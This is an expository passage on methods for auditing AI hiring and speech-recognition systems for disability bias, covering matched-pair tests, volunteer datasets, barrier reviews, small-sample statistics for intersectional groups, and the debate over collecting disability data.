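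Many recruitment systems convert each CV and job description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then rank candidates by how similar the lists are, instead of asking a language model to choose. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, tested such a system with 100 base candidates, five jobs and nine altered versions of the CVs, in which they varied sex, age, residence, language and signs of disability. Changes in scores and in who reached the shortlist stayed within the researchers' tolerances for every version. Results were borderline on two other measures, how far candidates moved in the ranking and how well the ranking placed qualified people. One of these borderline results was for the neutral CVs, which had no demographic signal.

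Six of the seven researchers work for the Indian arm of ManpowerGroup, a staffing company. The researchers present the results as an illustration of their method rather than an evaluation of a product in use. They sensibly added unqualified candidates, so that the test could detect people whom the system wrongly promoted as well as those it wrongly rejected. They also recommend that, when a language model ranks the CVs, a model from a different family should write them, because a model may rank CVs written in its own style higher.

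### Testing answers to disabled users

The same technique can test how a chatbot treats disabled people who use it. For *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) wrote 234 neutral questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology. They adapted each question to nine types of disability, producing 2,106 versions. One neutral question is about how parents can support their children's education at home, and one of its versions is about children with vision impairments.

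The researchers asked 21 models the questions and scored the answers for tone, for the social attitude they expressed, and for quality, which another language model judged. They counted how often the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% lower than its counterpart. For quality, this ranged from 23% of pairs for Phi-3.5-mini to 57% for the smallest Qwen model, with 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49% for GPT-4o. Answers were most often lower in quality for questions about speech impairments (48%) and most often more negative in tone for questions about hearing impairments (67%). Larger models made fewer factual errors but did no better on tone or social attitude.

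These percentages show how many pairs had a drop, not how large the drop was, and they are easy to overread. Tone scores fell in 50% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model, but they would fall in nearly half even if mentioning a disability had no effect and tone just varied from answer to answer. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also compared average scores on questions about visual impairment and found statistically significant differences, which is better evidence of an effect.

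The paired questions aren't equally difficult. A good answer about a blind child needs everything useful in the general answer plus some specialist knowledge. A lower score may therefore reflect a harder question, but a blind person who gets a worse answer is worse off whatever the reason. Some answers made obvious errors, such as recommending captions to blind people and screen readers to deaf people.

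In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) also examined the language of 2,820 hiring scenarios for tokenism and "inspirational" stereotypes. A model could describe a candidate in patronising terms and still recommend them, so an auditor should score the wording separately from the decision.

### What a stated disability does not reveal

All these tests measure how a system responds to a disability mentioned in the text. Most real applicants would not mention theirs, but the system may still treat them worse because of something their disability has affected. For example, a system could pass every matched-pair test on the word "autistic" and still reject most autistic applicants because of gaps in their employment.

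An auditor can instead make pairs of CVs that differ only in whether they have a two-year gap. Suppose the software advances 20% of the CVs without a gap and 10% of those with one. If 40% of disabled applicants and 10% of the others have such a gap, and nothing else differs, the software advances 16% of disabled applicants and 19% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.84. If 80% of disabled applicants have a gap, the ratio falls to 0.63. The auditor can get the 20% and 10% from the test, but needs disability labels to find out how common gaps are in each group.

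Pairs can also show whether two signals combine. When Wang and colleagues removed work experience from the CVs, models that had gone through alignment penalised disabled candidates more heavily, an effect that a test using only experienced candidates would have missed.

Speech, timing and gaze are harder to test because they do not appear in a CV. In March 2025 a deaf and Indigenous employee of the software company Intuit filed a complaint about HireVue's video interview platform, which she had to use when applying for a promotion. HR Dive reports that the complaint alleges the platform performs worse for deaf and non-white speakers, and that she had asked for human-generated captions. Both companies deny the allegations, according to Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*. Editing her CV would have tested neither the speech software nor the captions.

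Claims about gaze and facial expression need particular care. Tech Policy Press' *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate* originally stated that HireVue had dropped facial analysis after research showed that it penalised autistic people. The outlet later corrected the article to say that HireVue dropped the feature in 2020 and that there is no evidence it penalised autistic people. Software that scores facial expressions could plausibly disadvantage autistic applicants, but finding out requires testing it on autistic people's faces.

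### Volunteers who label their own data

An auditor can test speech or video software by recruiting disabled and non-disabled volunteers, asking them about disability, running their recordings through the system and comparing its error rates for the two groups. Volunteers know how the auditor will use their answers and can refuse to take part without losing a job.

The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person spoke. If a deaf applicant gives a 150-word answer and the transcript contains 45 errors, the rate is 30%.

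*Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech* (Green, MacDonald and colleagues, 2021) measured speech recognition errors for 432 people who reported that they had disordered speech. Each recorded at least 300 short phrases. General speech recognition had a median word error rate of 31%, while versions adapted to each speaker's recordings had a median of 4.6%. The figures are old for this technology, but most of the general software's errors came from how developers had trained it, since the adapted versions transcribed the same people far more accurately. Job applicants can rarely adapt an employer's interview software to their speech before using it.

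The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois, supported by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, collects recordings of people with conditions that can affect speech, such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. A 2025 speech recognition contest used more than 400 hours of these recordings from over 500 speakers, and the best entry had a word error rate of about 8%. To measure a gap in error rates, an auditor also needs recordings of people without these conditions saying the same sentences into similar microphones.

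Meta's Casual Conversations v2, released in 2023, is a dataset of 26,467 videos of disabled and non-disabled people. The 5,567 paid participants, in seven countries, reported details including their age, gender and disability. An auditor could run face or speech software on the videos and compare its errors across these self-reported groups.

Volunteers may differ from applicants in ways that change the result. Suppose a speech system has a word error rate of 5% for people with mild speech impairments and 40% for people with severe ones. If half the volunteers have severe impairments, their average is 22.5%. If only a tenth of the applicants with speech impairments have severe ones, the average for all applicants with speech impairments is 8.5%. Reweighting the volunteers' results to match the applicants requires information about the applicants' impairments, which the employer lacks. Reporting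 the two error rates separately is therefore better than publishing one average.

An applicant who has one chance to answer and a timer on the screen is also under more pressure than a volunteer reading a sentence at home with as many attempts as they like. Anxiety or fatigue can affect speech, and volunteers whose symptoms vary may choose to record on a good day. People who cannot use the recording website will not be in the dataset.

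Even a large dataset can miss rare cases. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a response to a US government consultation, gives the example of a wheelchair user who propels herself backwards with her feet. A self-driving car may fail to recognise her, and testing it on a dataset with hundreds of other wheelchair users might not reveal the problem.

An error gap also doesn't measure the gap in selection rates. If software scores an interview from its transcript, some mistakes will make no difference and others will turn a good answer into nonsense. The auditor can measure something closer to the selection decision by having volunteers answer real interview questions, then scoring both the automatic transcript and a human-corrected version. The difference between those scores shows how much the transcription errors lowered each speaker's score.

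Data on real applicants avoid these problems, although the label may be narrow. Glazko and colleagues cite a 2023 study of a hiring assessment with data on 400,000 people. It compared candidates who used the accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with those who did not, and found that the developer's methods for reducing disparities worked. However, the comparison group included disabled people who did not use one of the three accommodations.

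### Barrier review

In a barrier review, reviewers first list everything the tool requires of people, such as quick reactions or clear speech, and work out which impairments would make each requirement harder to meet. For each requirement, they then check whether the job requires it too. Disabled testers try the tool with their own equipment, because experts who only read the specification may not notice that a screen reader skips a button.

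A recent complaint shows what such a review can find. On 6 October 2026, the civil liberties group ACLU and its Northern California branch asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests (ACLU, 2026). The complaint focuses on Emotify, a test of emotional intelligence in which applicants interpret facial expressions. It alleges that Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism and related conditions, and may screen out qualified people with those conditions.

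According to Criteria's help page *Emotify*, the test has three parts. The table shows how a reviewer might begin. Its last two columns give examples of what to investigate, not findings about the test.

| Part of the test | What it demands | Who might find it harder | What to check about the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Faces | Identifying the emotion on a face, in 30 rounds of 3 seconds each | Autistic people, people with low vision, people who respond slowly because of a motor impairment | Does the work depend on reading faces within seconds? |
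| Emotional Ties | Reading everyday situations and predicting their emotional consequences, in 10 rounds of up to a minute | People with dyslexia or an intellectual disability | Do staff have to make such predictions from written text? |
| Emotions in Action | Choosing the most effective way to manage emotions, in 14 rounds of up to a minute | People who need longer to read or decide | Is there one best response, and does it matter in this role? |

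Under the three-second limit, someone who recognises every expression but takes five seconds to move a pointer would get a low score for perceiving emotion. A reviewer could check for this by giving the same people the test with and without the limit. If their scores rise sharply without it, the test is partly measuring speed.

The ACLU also argues that Emotify is probably unlawful whatever its effect on scores, an argument that doesn't require data on how many autistic applicants failed. The group says Emotify is likely a disability-related inquiry or a medical examination because it resembles a diagnostic test and may reveal a disability. California and federal law prohibit both before a conditional job offer.

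The group's announcement contains no reply from Criteria. The company's marketing page, *Hire Emotionally Intelligent People*, describes Emotify as an objective test of ability, with no influence from self-report or other potential biases. Testing ability directly prevents applicants from describing themselves too generously, as they can in a questionnaire. But it does not make the test fair to autistic applicants, who may be worse at matching photographs to emotions but just as good at the job.

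The allegations are unproven, and the announcement includes no scores for autistic and non-autistic applicants. If Emotify resembles a test that clinicians use to distinguish autistic people from others, the two groups will probably score differently. The size of the gap would depend on the questions and the pass mark, so Criteria could answer much of the complaint by publishing results for autistic volunteers.

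Reviewers can also compare a test's questions with diagnostic criteria. In 2024 the ACLU complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about tests from Aon, a consulting firm. According to Legal Dive, one of the personality tests asked applicants how much they agreed with the statement "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face". Law360 reports that the ACLU pointed out that some questions match those in the Autism Spectrum Quotient, a common self-assessment for autism. The ACLU also argued that questions about "positivity" and "composure" could give unfairly low scores to people with depression or anxiety. *In re Aon Consulting FTC Act complaint* (ACLU, 2024) adds that the group had filed discrimination charges on behalf of an autistic applicant who encountered two of the tests. Reviewers can make this kind of comparison in a few days, before an employer buys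 the product.

Evaluators often disagree about what counts as harm. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) worked with disabled people, including more than 100 workshop participants, to develop a list of harms. They then put 175 prompts to three language models, and two of four evaluators judged each of the 525 responses. All four had personal experience of disability, yet the pairs disagreed on 27% of responses. They agreed least about pity and about ignoring a disability where it was relevant. After another person settled the disagreements, 24% of responses counted as harmful.

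More than half of the prompts tried to provoke harmful responses, so ordinary users would probably see fewer of them. But 14% of the harmless-looking prompts also led to harmful responses. In one example, a model told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was cooked. The evaluators had experience of mobility impairments, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, but not deafness, which may have affected what they noticed in answers to deaf users. An auditor should therefore recruit at least two testers for each major type of impairment and publish their disagreements along with the final verdict.

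A barrier review cannot show how many people a barrier excludes. A button that screen readers skip might stop two or two hundred of 5,000 applicants. The employer should fix it in either case, and under the American "screen out" standard even one excluded applicant may have a claim.

### Choosing a method

An employer can begin with a barrier review, which may show that a test is unsuitable before anyone has to take it. The employer can then run matched-pair tests each time the supplier updates the software, and also test with volunteers if the system analyses speech, faces or movement. Even if all three methods give good results, the employer still won't know the selection rate for disabled applicants. The table shows which questions an employer can answer with each method.

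| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Does the system react to a stated disability when qualifications are the same? | Matched-pair test |
| Does it penalise an employment gap or missing experience? | Matched-pair test that varies the gap or experience |
| Does it make more mistakes with deaf people's speech or disabled people's faces? | Volunteer test set |
| Does the test demand something that the job does not? | Barrier review |
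| Can people complete it with a screen reader, captions or a keyboard? | Barrier review with disabled testers |
| What share of disabled applicants did the system advance, and how does that compare with others? | Labelled outcome data only |
| How much do gaps, timing and speech errors together reduce disabled applicants' chances? | Labelled outcome data only |
| Did a change to the system narrow the gap among real applicants? | Labelled outcome data only, from before and after the change |

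## Small groups: types of disability and overlapping identities

Even an accurate selection rate for disabled applicants can hide severe harm to some of them. Suppose an employer uses software to score spoken interviews, and 25 of its 500 disabled applicants are deaf people whose speech the software cannot transcribe. The software rejects all 25 and advances 20% of everyone else, disabled or not. The selection rate for disabled applicants is then 95 / 500 = 19%, and the impact ratio is 0.95, so the software passes the audit.

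Auditing disability and sex separately can miss harm to disabled women in the same way. If the software advances 10% of disabled women and 30% of disabled men, and equal numbers of each apply, disabled applicants overall advance at 20%, the same rate as everyone else. Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019) point out in *Disability, Bias, and AI* that people with the "same" disability live very different lives depending on their race, class and gender. An auditor therefore has reason to examine each type of disability and each intersectional group (people who share two or more marginalised identities), but these groups soon become very small.

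### How results differ between disabilities

In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) tested speech recognition on 41 people across five conditions. They measured the character error rate, the share of characters the software gets wrong. The table compares Whisper, a widely used system from OpenAI, with a system the researchers trained on impaired speech. The ranges are 95% intervals.

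| Condition | Speakers | Whisper | Range for Whisper | Trained on impaired speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 11 | 8.0% | 3.7–13.2% | 4.8% |
| ALS (motor neurone disease) | 10 | 11.6% | 6.3–21.4% | 5.0% |
| Down syndrome | 7 | 15.1% | 10.5–20.7% | 7.0% |
| Cerebral palsy | 9 | 19.6% | 11.9–30.8% | 8.5% |
| Stroke | 4 | 20.8% | 6.8–41.7% | 8.6% |
| All | 41 | 12.7% | 9.4–16.5% | 6.1% |

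Whisper's average of 12.7% is higher than its result for people with Parkinson's disease and lower than its result for people with cerebral palsy. The stroke result is almost useless, because four speakers cannot represent everyone who has had a stroke. Those four made 508 recordings, but more recordings of them would not solve this. Nguyen and colleagues advise developers to count speakers rather than recordings.

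People with the same diagnosis also differ. The researchers grouped 124 speakers by how many mistakes Whisper made with their speech, then tested another general-purpose system on them. On sentences that were not in the researchers' own training data, that system got 2.4% of characters wrong for the group with the fewest Whisper mistakes and 52% for the group with the most. Grouping people by one system's errors tends to produce a gap in another's, but this gap is much wider than the gap between diagnoses. A label such as "cerebral palsy" is therefore a poor guide to how well the software will work for a particular person.

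An average error rate also depends on who is in the test. In the 2025 contest, where the winning system had a word error rate of about 8%, people with Parkinson's disease recorded about three quarters of the test speech. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) could not report separate results for Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke because too few speakers had them. In the next contest, only 13 of the 193 people in the hidden test sets had Parkinson's disease. A system could therefore score worse in that contest without becoming less accurate for anyone.

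Neither contest covered deaf speech. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), filed for the deaf employee who challenged HireVue's video interview, cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard of hearing speakers. *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026) reports earlier research in which commercial systems had word error rates above 70% even for deaf speakers whom people understand easily. Yet deaf people's experiences vary too. For *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), DeVries, Okosi and colleagues recruited 20 deaf and hard of hearing people, most of whom use spoken English. Five of them reported how often a voice assistant at home understood them. One answered all of the time, two more than half the time and two less than half.

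### Disabled people as outliers

Trewin warns that learning systems treat rare cases as noise. This applies to many disabled people because they are outliers, whose data look unlike anyone else's. Developers generally prefer simple models that fit most of the data, and these models may give outliers poor or unfairly negative predictions. Testing every subgroup for this is impractical because most have too few members.

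*Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) adds that some systems look for outliers to penalise them. Fraud detectors and tests that separate humans from bots often treat an unusual completion time as suspicious. People who use a screen reader, operate a computer with a single switch or read slowly because of dyslexia can have unusual times. Many of the paper's examples are presented as hypotheses to test, and later speech results support the ones about speech.

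More training data does not always help. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researcher Jutta Treviranus tested self-driving software on a simulated wheelchair user who moves backwards. The software ran the user over, and did so with greater confidence after training on more examples of wheelchair users. Most wheelchair users move forwards, so the extra examples probably taught the software more about them than about the user it had failed to recognise.

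People may also have several impairments at once. Mankoff, Kasnitz and colleagues warn in *Areas of Strategic Visibility* (2021) that the impairments can interact, and that sorting people by a single diagnosis often excludes those with more than one. For example, a deafblind applicant may be unable to use either the captions that help deaf people or the audio that helps blind people. Adding the average effects of deafness and blindness would not predict this.

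Trewin's suggestion of comparing similar applicants, known as individual fairness, does not require a large group. An auditor could take one deaf applicant, find hearing applicants who gave equally good interview answers, and check whether the software gave them similar scores.

Mankoff and colleagues use activity tracking to illustrate how hard it is to choose a fair measure of similarity. Comparing people by how fast they move might favour wheelchair users, and comparing them by the variety of their exercise might favour people without a chronic illness. Comparing them by the time they spend exerting themselves would be fairer to a wider range of people. In the interview example, the auditor should compare answers that a person has transcribed, because the software's transcripts contain the errors the auditor is investigating.

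Individual fairness also does not correct for differences that arose before the application. If past discrimination by employers left a blind applicant with less work experience, the method compares that applicant with others who have little experience, and all of them may be rejected. The method is best for checking whether a system mishandles a particular person's data, and it cannot replace a group selection rate.

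### How 10,000 applicants become 29

Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs and an auditor wants to know how software treats disabled Black women. The margin of error for a selection rate *p* among *n* people is about:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The table applies this to a selection rate of 20%. It assumes that 15% of applicants are disabled, 13% of those are Black, half of those are women, and 30% of disabled Black women disclose their disability.

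| Group | People | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 10,000 | 0.8 points |
| Disabled | 1,500 | 2.0 points |
| Disabled and Black | 195 | 5.6 points |
| Disabled Black women | 98 | 7.9 points |
| Disabled Black women who disclose | 29 | 14.6 points |

If the software advances 20% of disabled Black women and 30% of other applicants, the gap is ten points, but the margin of error for the 29 with labels is nearly 15 points. A standard significance test would detect the gap only if the software advanced three or fewer of the 29, which would happen about one time in seven. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the auditor would need about 150 disabled Black women with labels, which would require more than 50,000 applicants if they made up the same share of the pool.

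Finding "no significant difference" in a group of 29 people is therefore almost no evidence of fair treatment. The auditor should publish the number of people and the margin of error beside each rate, unless a group is so small that the figures could identify someone.

Of the problems an auditor can fix, the 30% disclosure rate adds the most to the margin of error. If all 98 women disclosed, the margin would fall to about 8 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that the 29 women who disclose resemble the 69 who do not, which may be untrue.

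### Labels that miss some groups more than others

The risk of being missed by a disability label depends partly on a person's sex and ethnicity. In the US panel that Rennane and Morris studied, women made up 61% of the people who counted as disabled only under the ACS-6, but 46% of those who counted only because they identified themselves as disabled. Hispanic people made up 25% of the first group and 11% of the second. The share of Black people did not differ significantly between the two groups.

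A rough calculation from the published shares suggests that, among people who answered "yes" to an ACS-6 question, about 43% of Hispanic respondents identified as disabled, compared with 63% of others. The same calculation gives a much smaller difference by sex, with about 58% of women and 62% of others identifying as disabled. An employer that relies on self-identification would therefore miss many more disabled Hispanic applicants than the overall disclosure rate would lead it to expect.

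Functional questions skew the sample differently. By the same calculation, the ACS-6 missed about 28% of the women who identified as disabled and 38% of the others who did. Switching measures could therefore change the apparent gap between disabled women and disabled men, even if the software's decisions stayed the same. Asking both kinds of question and counting a "yes" to either would reduce the problem.

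Medical records depend on who gets a diagnosis. Kamikubo and colleagues cite a common estimate that doctors diagnose about four boys with autism for every girl. The ratio is about 2 to 1 among autistic children with an intellectual disability and about 6 to 1 among those labelled "high-functioning". One proposed explanation is that many autistic girls without an intellectual disability hide their traits and the diagnostic criteria miss them. The ratios alone do not prove this, because autism could be more common in boys, but other research points to late and mistaken diagnoses among women. Many older autistic adults also waited a very long time for a diagnosis.

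An auditor who identifies autistic people by diagnosis will get the wrong selection rate for autistic women if the software advances diagnosed and undiagnosed women at different rates. If the rates are the same, missing the undiagnosed women only makes the sample smaller. Suppose 200 autistic men and 200 autistic women apply for jobs, and all the men have a diagnosis. The software advances 30 of the men, or 15%.

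| Example | Autistic women with a diagnosis | Selection rate the auditor sees for women | True rate for all 200 women | Rate for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gap | 100 | 10 / 100 = 10% | 30 / 200 = 15% | 15% |
| Hidden gap | 60 | 9 / 60 = 15% | 16 / 200 = 8% | 15% |

In the first example, the software advances 10% of autistic people with obvious traits and 20% of those with subtler ones, whatever their sex. Half of each sex have obvious traits, so the software advances 15% of autistic women and 15% of autistic men. Among the women, doctors have diagnosed only those with obvious traits, so the auditor finds a rate of 10% for women and reports a five-point gap between the sexes that does not exist.

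In the second case, the software treats autistic women worse than autistic men. Most of the 60 women with a diagnosis paid for a private assessment, and their money also bought them better qualifications. The software advances these women as often as the men, but it advances only 7 of the 140 women without a diagnosis. The auditor finds no gap among people with a diagnosis and so misses the gap of seven percentage points between all autistic women and men.

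Correcting either result would require separate error rates for autistic women and autistic men, and rates estimated from small validation samples would also have wide margins of error.

### Who is in existing disability datasets

An auditor with too few applicants might look for an existing dataset with more disabled people. Kamikubo and colleagues examined the documentation of 190 datasets that researchers had collected from disabled people and older adults between 1984 and 2021. The datasets include recordings of people with speech impairments, videos of deaf signers and photographs taken by blind people.

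Of the 190 datasets, 103 reported gender, 89 reported age and only 9 reported race or ethnicity. For 71, the researchers found no information on age, gender, race or education. Of the nine that reported race or ethnicity, eight came from US institutions and one from Britain. Their categories were inconsistent, so the researchers could not compare racial composition across types of disability.

In the datasets that reported gender, men and boys made up an average of 60.1% of contributors. The imbalance was greatest for disabilities whose diagnosis rates differ most by gender. Women and girls made up 33.1% of contributors to autism datasets and 27.9% of contributors to developmental disability datasets, but 50.2% of contributors to vision datasets. Only one dataset reported a gender other than male or female.

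Older people were better represented, with nearly half of the datasets that reported age including someone aged 65 or over. Datasets on autism, developmental disabilities and learning disabilities, however, lacked older adults. Overall, accessibility datasets are more varied by age than many general AI datasets, which critics have faulted for having too few older people.

These figures cover published research datasets, not the private ones that companies use, and they give a study of one person the same weight as a study of hundreds. Only 36% of the datasets with age information gave each contributor's age, and most of the others gave averages or ranges. This is a practical problem for intersectional audits. A summary might report that 30% of contributors are women and 20% are over 65, but not how many are both. To measure errors for older disabled women, an auditor needs each person's characteristics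 linked to their recording.

### Testing combinations with invented candidates

Tests with fictional candidates can avoid small samples because researchers can create as many profiles as they need, for example of disabled Black women. *ABLEIST*, by Phutane and colleagues, used this approach to study combinations of disability with gender, nationality and caste.

The researchers wrote 47 candidate profiles, one of which stated no identity. The disabled candidates were blind, were autistic or had cerebral palsy. Some profiles also described the candidate as a man, a woman or transgender. The researchers varied nationality between American and Indian in the American hiring scenarios, and caste between Brahmin and Dalit in the Indian ones. Brahmins are historically associated with authority, while Dalits were long restricted to stigmatised work.

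They then asked six language models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, to write conversations in which two hiring managers discuss each of the 47 candidates. Each model wrote five conversations per candidate for a teaching job and five for a software job, for a total of 2,820 conversations. The researchers looked for eight kinds of harm, using definitions that disabled experts had helped refine. They labelled 165 conversations themselves, checked GPT-5's labels against their own, and then used GPT-5 to label the rest.

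At least one kind of harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those about the candidate with no stated identity. The type of harm depended on the disability. The models often treated a blind candidate as competent only with assistive technology, and credited autistic candidates with extraordinary focus or logic.

Five of the harms were specific to disability, such as assuming that a candidate needs rescuing. These appeared in nearly every conversation about a disabled candidate, so they could hardly become more common for women or Dalits. The other three were tokenism (valuing someone mainly for diversity), treating someone as an inspiration, and attributing superhuman qualities to them. On average, these became 10% to 51% more common when the researchers gave the candidate a marginalised gender or caste, and 6% more common when they made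 the candidate a man or a Brahmin. Some models generated text suggesting that hiring a marginalised disabled candidate could help an employer fill diversity quotas or obtain government incentives.

Phutane and colleagues conclude that the harms compound instead of adding up. Their evidence for this is weak on gender, because the profiles include disabled women but apparently no non-disabled women. If the models would have written tokenising remarks about any woman, part of the increase comes from gender alone. Separating the effects requires comparing a disabled woman, a disabled man, a non-disabled woman and a non-disabled man. The comparison with the candidate who had no stated identity has a similar weakness, since a model has little opportunity to stereotype a disability that the profile doesn't mention.

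The results are a good reason to include combinations of identities in tests of hiring software. But the study scored the text the models wrote, not which candidates they selected, so it does not give a selection rate for disabled Dalit women.

### Getting more from a small sample

**Pooling years or employers** is the simplest way to enlarge a group. Five years of applications would give the auditor about 146 disabled Black women who disclosed, and reduce the margin of error from 15 points to 6.5. But the supplier may have changed the software several times in that period, so the average could describe a version that no longer exists. Some people will also have applied more than once, so the sample contains less information than its size suggests.

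Pooling data from several employers can create a gap even when each employer treats all groups alike. Suppose one employer advances 10% of applicants from every group and another advances 40%. If 80% of disabled Black women apply to the first employer and 20% to the second, 16% of them advance overall. If other applicants divide equally between the two, 25% of them advance. The auditor should therefore calculate the gap within each employer and then average the gaps. Pooling also requires all the employers to have asked the same disability question, and EU limits on sharing disability data may prevent them from combining individual records.

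**Oversampling** means deliberately collecting more data from a small group. The number of applicants is fixed, but the auditor can identify more of those who are disabled. In the example, about 650 of the 10,000 applicants are Black women. If the employer already records race and sex, an independent interviewer could contact all 650 and ask about disability, where the law permits. If 80% responded, the auditor would identify about 78 disabled Black women instead of 29, which would reduce the margin to 9 points. When calculating a rate for all disabled applicants, the auditor must give each of these women less weight, or the result will overrepresent them. The method also puts more demands on people who may already receive many requests to take part in research.

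**Partial pooling** borrows information from similar groups. A multilevel model, a statistical model that estimates many related groups together, first predicts a group's selection rate from the rates of larger groups. It then combines this prediction with the group's own result:

estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here *s* is the standard error of the group's own rate, and τ is how far true group rates typically differ from their predictions. Small groups have a large *s*, so the model gives the prediction more weight.

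Suppose the software advanced 3 of the 29 disabled Black women, or 10.3%, and the model predicts 20% from the overall results for disabled applicants, Black applicants and women. If *s* is 7.4 points and τ is 5 points, *w* is 0.31 and the estimate is 0.31 × 10.3 + 0.69 × 20 = 17%. The margin of error falls from nearly 15 points to about 8 if the model's assumptions hold. If there were 290 women and the same 10.3% advanced, *w* would be 0.82 and the estimate would be 12%.

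This usually gives more accurate estimates across many groups than treating each one alone, but it can seriously mislead a disability audit. If the software really advances only 10% of disabled Black women, the model's estimate will miss most of the problem because their treatment is unusual. The model assumes that an unusual result is probably noise, an assumption Trewin criticises in machine learning. The auditor should therefore publish the raw counts beside the model's estimates.

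It also matters which groups are pooled. For software that transcribes speech, it makes more sense to borrow information between deaf people and people with cerebral palsy than between deaf people and wheelchair users. A barrier review can guide this choice by identifying who faces the same obstacle. Diagnoses are less useful because speech recognition errors vary so much among people who share one.

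**Correcting for many comparisons** reduces false alarms. An auditor who examines six types of disability, two sexes and five racial groups has 60 combinations to test. Even if the software treated everyone alike, about three would show a statistically significant difference by chance at the usual 5% level. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.083%.

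For small groups, that threshold can be impossible to reach. If the normal selection rate is 20%, the chance that the software would reject all 29 disabled Black women is 0.8²⁹, or about 0.15%. The software could reject every one of them and the auditor would still have to report no significant difference. Methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, are less strict but still make bias against small groups harder to detect.

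It is better to use complaints and a barrier review to choose a few comparisons before looking at the data. Nguyen and colleagues found that setting pass-or-fail rules in advance and testing on separate groups of speakers stopped them from adopting changes that suited only one group. The auditor can still examine the other combinations, but should treat any gaps as leads to investigate. A missed problem can leave people without jobs, while a false alarm takes up some of the employer's staff time.

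### When numbers are not enough

Some groups will be too small for any of these methods. *What is the Point of Fairness?* (Bennett and Keyes, 2019) warns that fairness techniques may benefit disabled people who are otherwise privileged, while harming those who are outliers in several ways. An audit that ignores every group below a minimum size could have this effect, because the employer would fix only the gaps the auditor could measure.

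The employee in the HireVue complaint belongs to such a group. She is a deaf Pawnee woman who uses American Sign Language and speaks English with a deaf accent. Her employer, Intuit, is unlikely to have enough similar applicants to calculate a selection rate. The ACLU supports her case with her work history and separate research on how speech recognition performs for deaf people and for Indigenous speakers of English.

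According to the complaint, Intuit had already used software to check whether she followed a script with customers. The software misheard her and recorded departures from the script that she had not made. She and her manager worked out the cause, but Intuit moved her from telephone calls to written chat instead of correcting the measure. She was later promoted to a role supporting about 400 tax associates and received a bonus every year. In 2024, Intuit rejected her for a further promotion after the HireVue interview, and the feedback included advice to "practice active listening".

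Both companies deny the allegations, and one person's account cannot establish how often the software fails. But an investigator can check the mechanism her account identifies, even if few people share her identities, by having the software score both the automatic transcript of her answers and a corrected one. Testing whether her deaf accent and her dialect caused more errors together than separately would require recordings from other speakers.

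Guo and colleagues think that benchmarks may be enough to reveal unequal allocation or quality of service, but that detecting stereotyping and demeaning treatment may also require qualitative research. Interviews can reveal demeaning treatment that does not change selection rates, such as an applicant having to prove to a camera that they are human. They can also reach people who gave up before submitting an application and so never entered the data. The auditor should look for these people outside the applicant file, for example through organisations of disabled people of colour, and pay them for their time.

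## Risks of collecting disability data and who should control it

Very small groups are the hardest to audit, and their members are the easiest to identify. To calculate a reliable selection rate for disabled Black women, an auditor needs more of them to disclose a disability, but each disclosure could identify someone because the group is so small. Critics doubt that the benefit of collecting this data justifies the risk. Their case is strongest against collecting disability data to train AI systems. Auditors need data from fewer people, can delete it sooner and can keep it from the company that built the system, but some of the objections still apply to audits.

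### The case for and against wider collection

In *The Limits of Representation* (2026), an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, disability human rights scholar Philippa Duell-Piening questions the assumptions that more disability data can correct AI bias, that organisations can keep the data safe, and that they can gather representative data while respecting human rights.

In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* (2026), the European Disability Forum (EDF), an umbrella group of disability organisations, objects to the EU's Article 4a, which lets organisations process disability data to look for bias without asking for consent. EDF points out that an employer or public agency would often decide for itself whether it needs the data, how much to use and whether it has stayed within the limits. It also fears that companies will treat disabled people as "free raw material". A company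 could use videos of deaf signers or recordings of people with atypical speech to improve its products without paying them.

Aboulafia and colleagues, by contrast, want organisations to record disability wherever they already record age, race, ethnicity and gender. Without such data, they argue, auditing is "minimally useful". They also say that disabled people stop taking part in data collection that excludes them, so the next dataset represents them even less. But they reject mass surveillance and any collection without people's knowledge or consent, so their position on consent is close to EDF's.

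Supporters of collection can also cite Article 31 of the UN disability convention, which requires states to "collect appropriate information, including statistical and research data". This information is meant to help governments put the convention into effect (Zhuang and Goggin, 2025, *Toward Disability Data Justice*). Article 31 therefore supports official surveys and audits of public services more directly than it supports a private company's training dataset. It also requires states to protect people's privacy.

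Disabled people have often asked to be counted. Zhuang and Goggin write that disabled people and their organisations in Singapore had been asking since at least the late 1980s, but the census first included disability in 2020. Counting has also harmed people. The 1840 US census recorded people labelled "insane" or "idiots", and others used the results to help justify the marginalisation of free Black Americans.

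### Whether more data reduces bias

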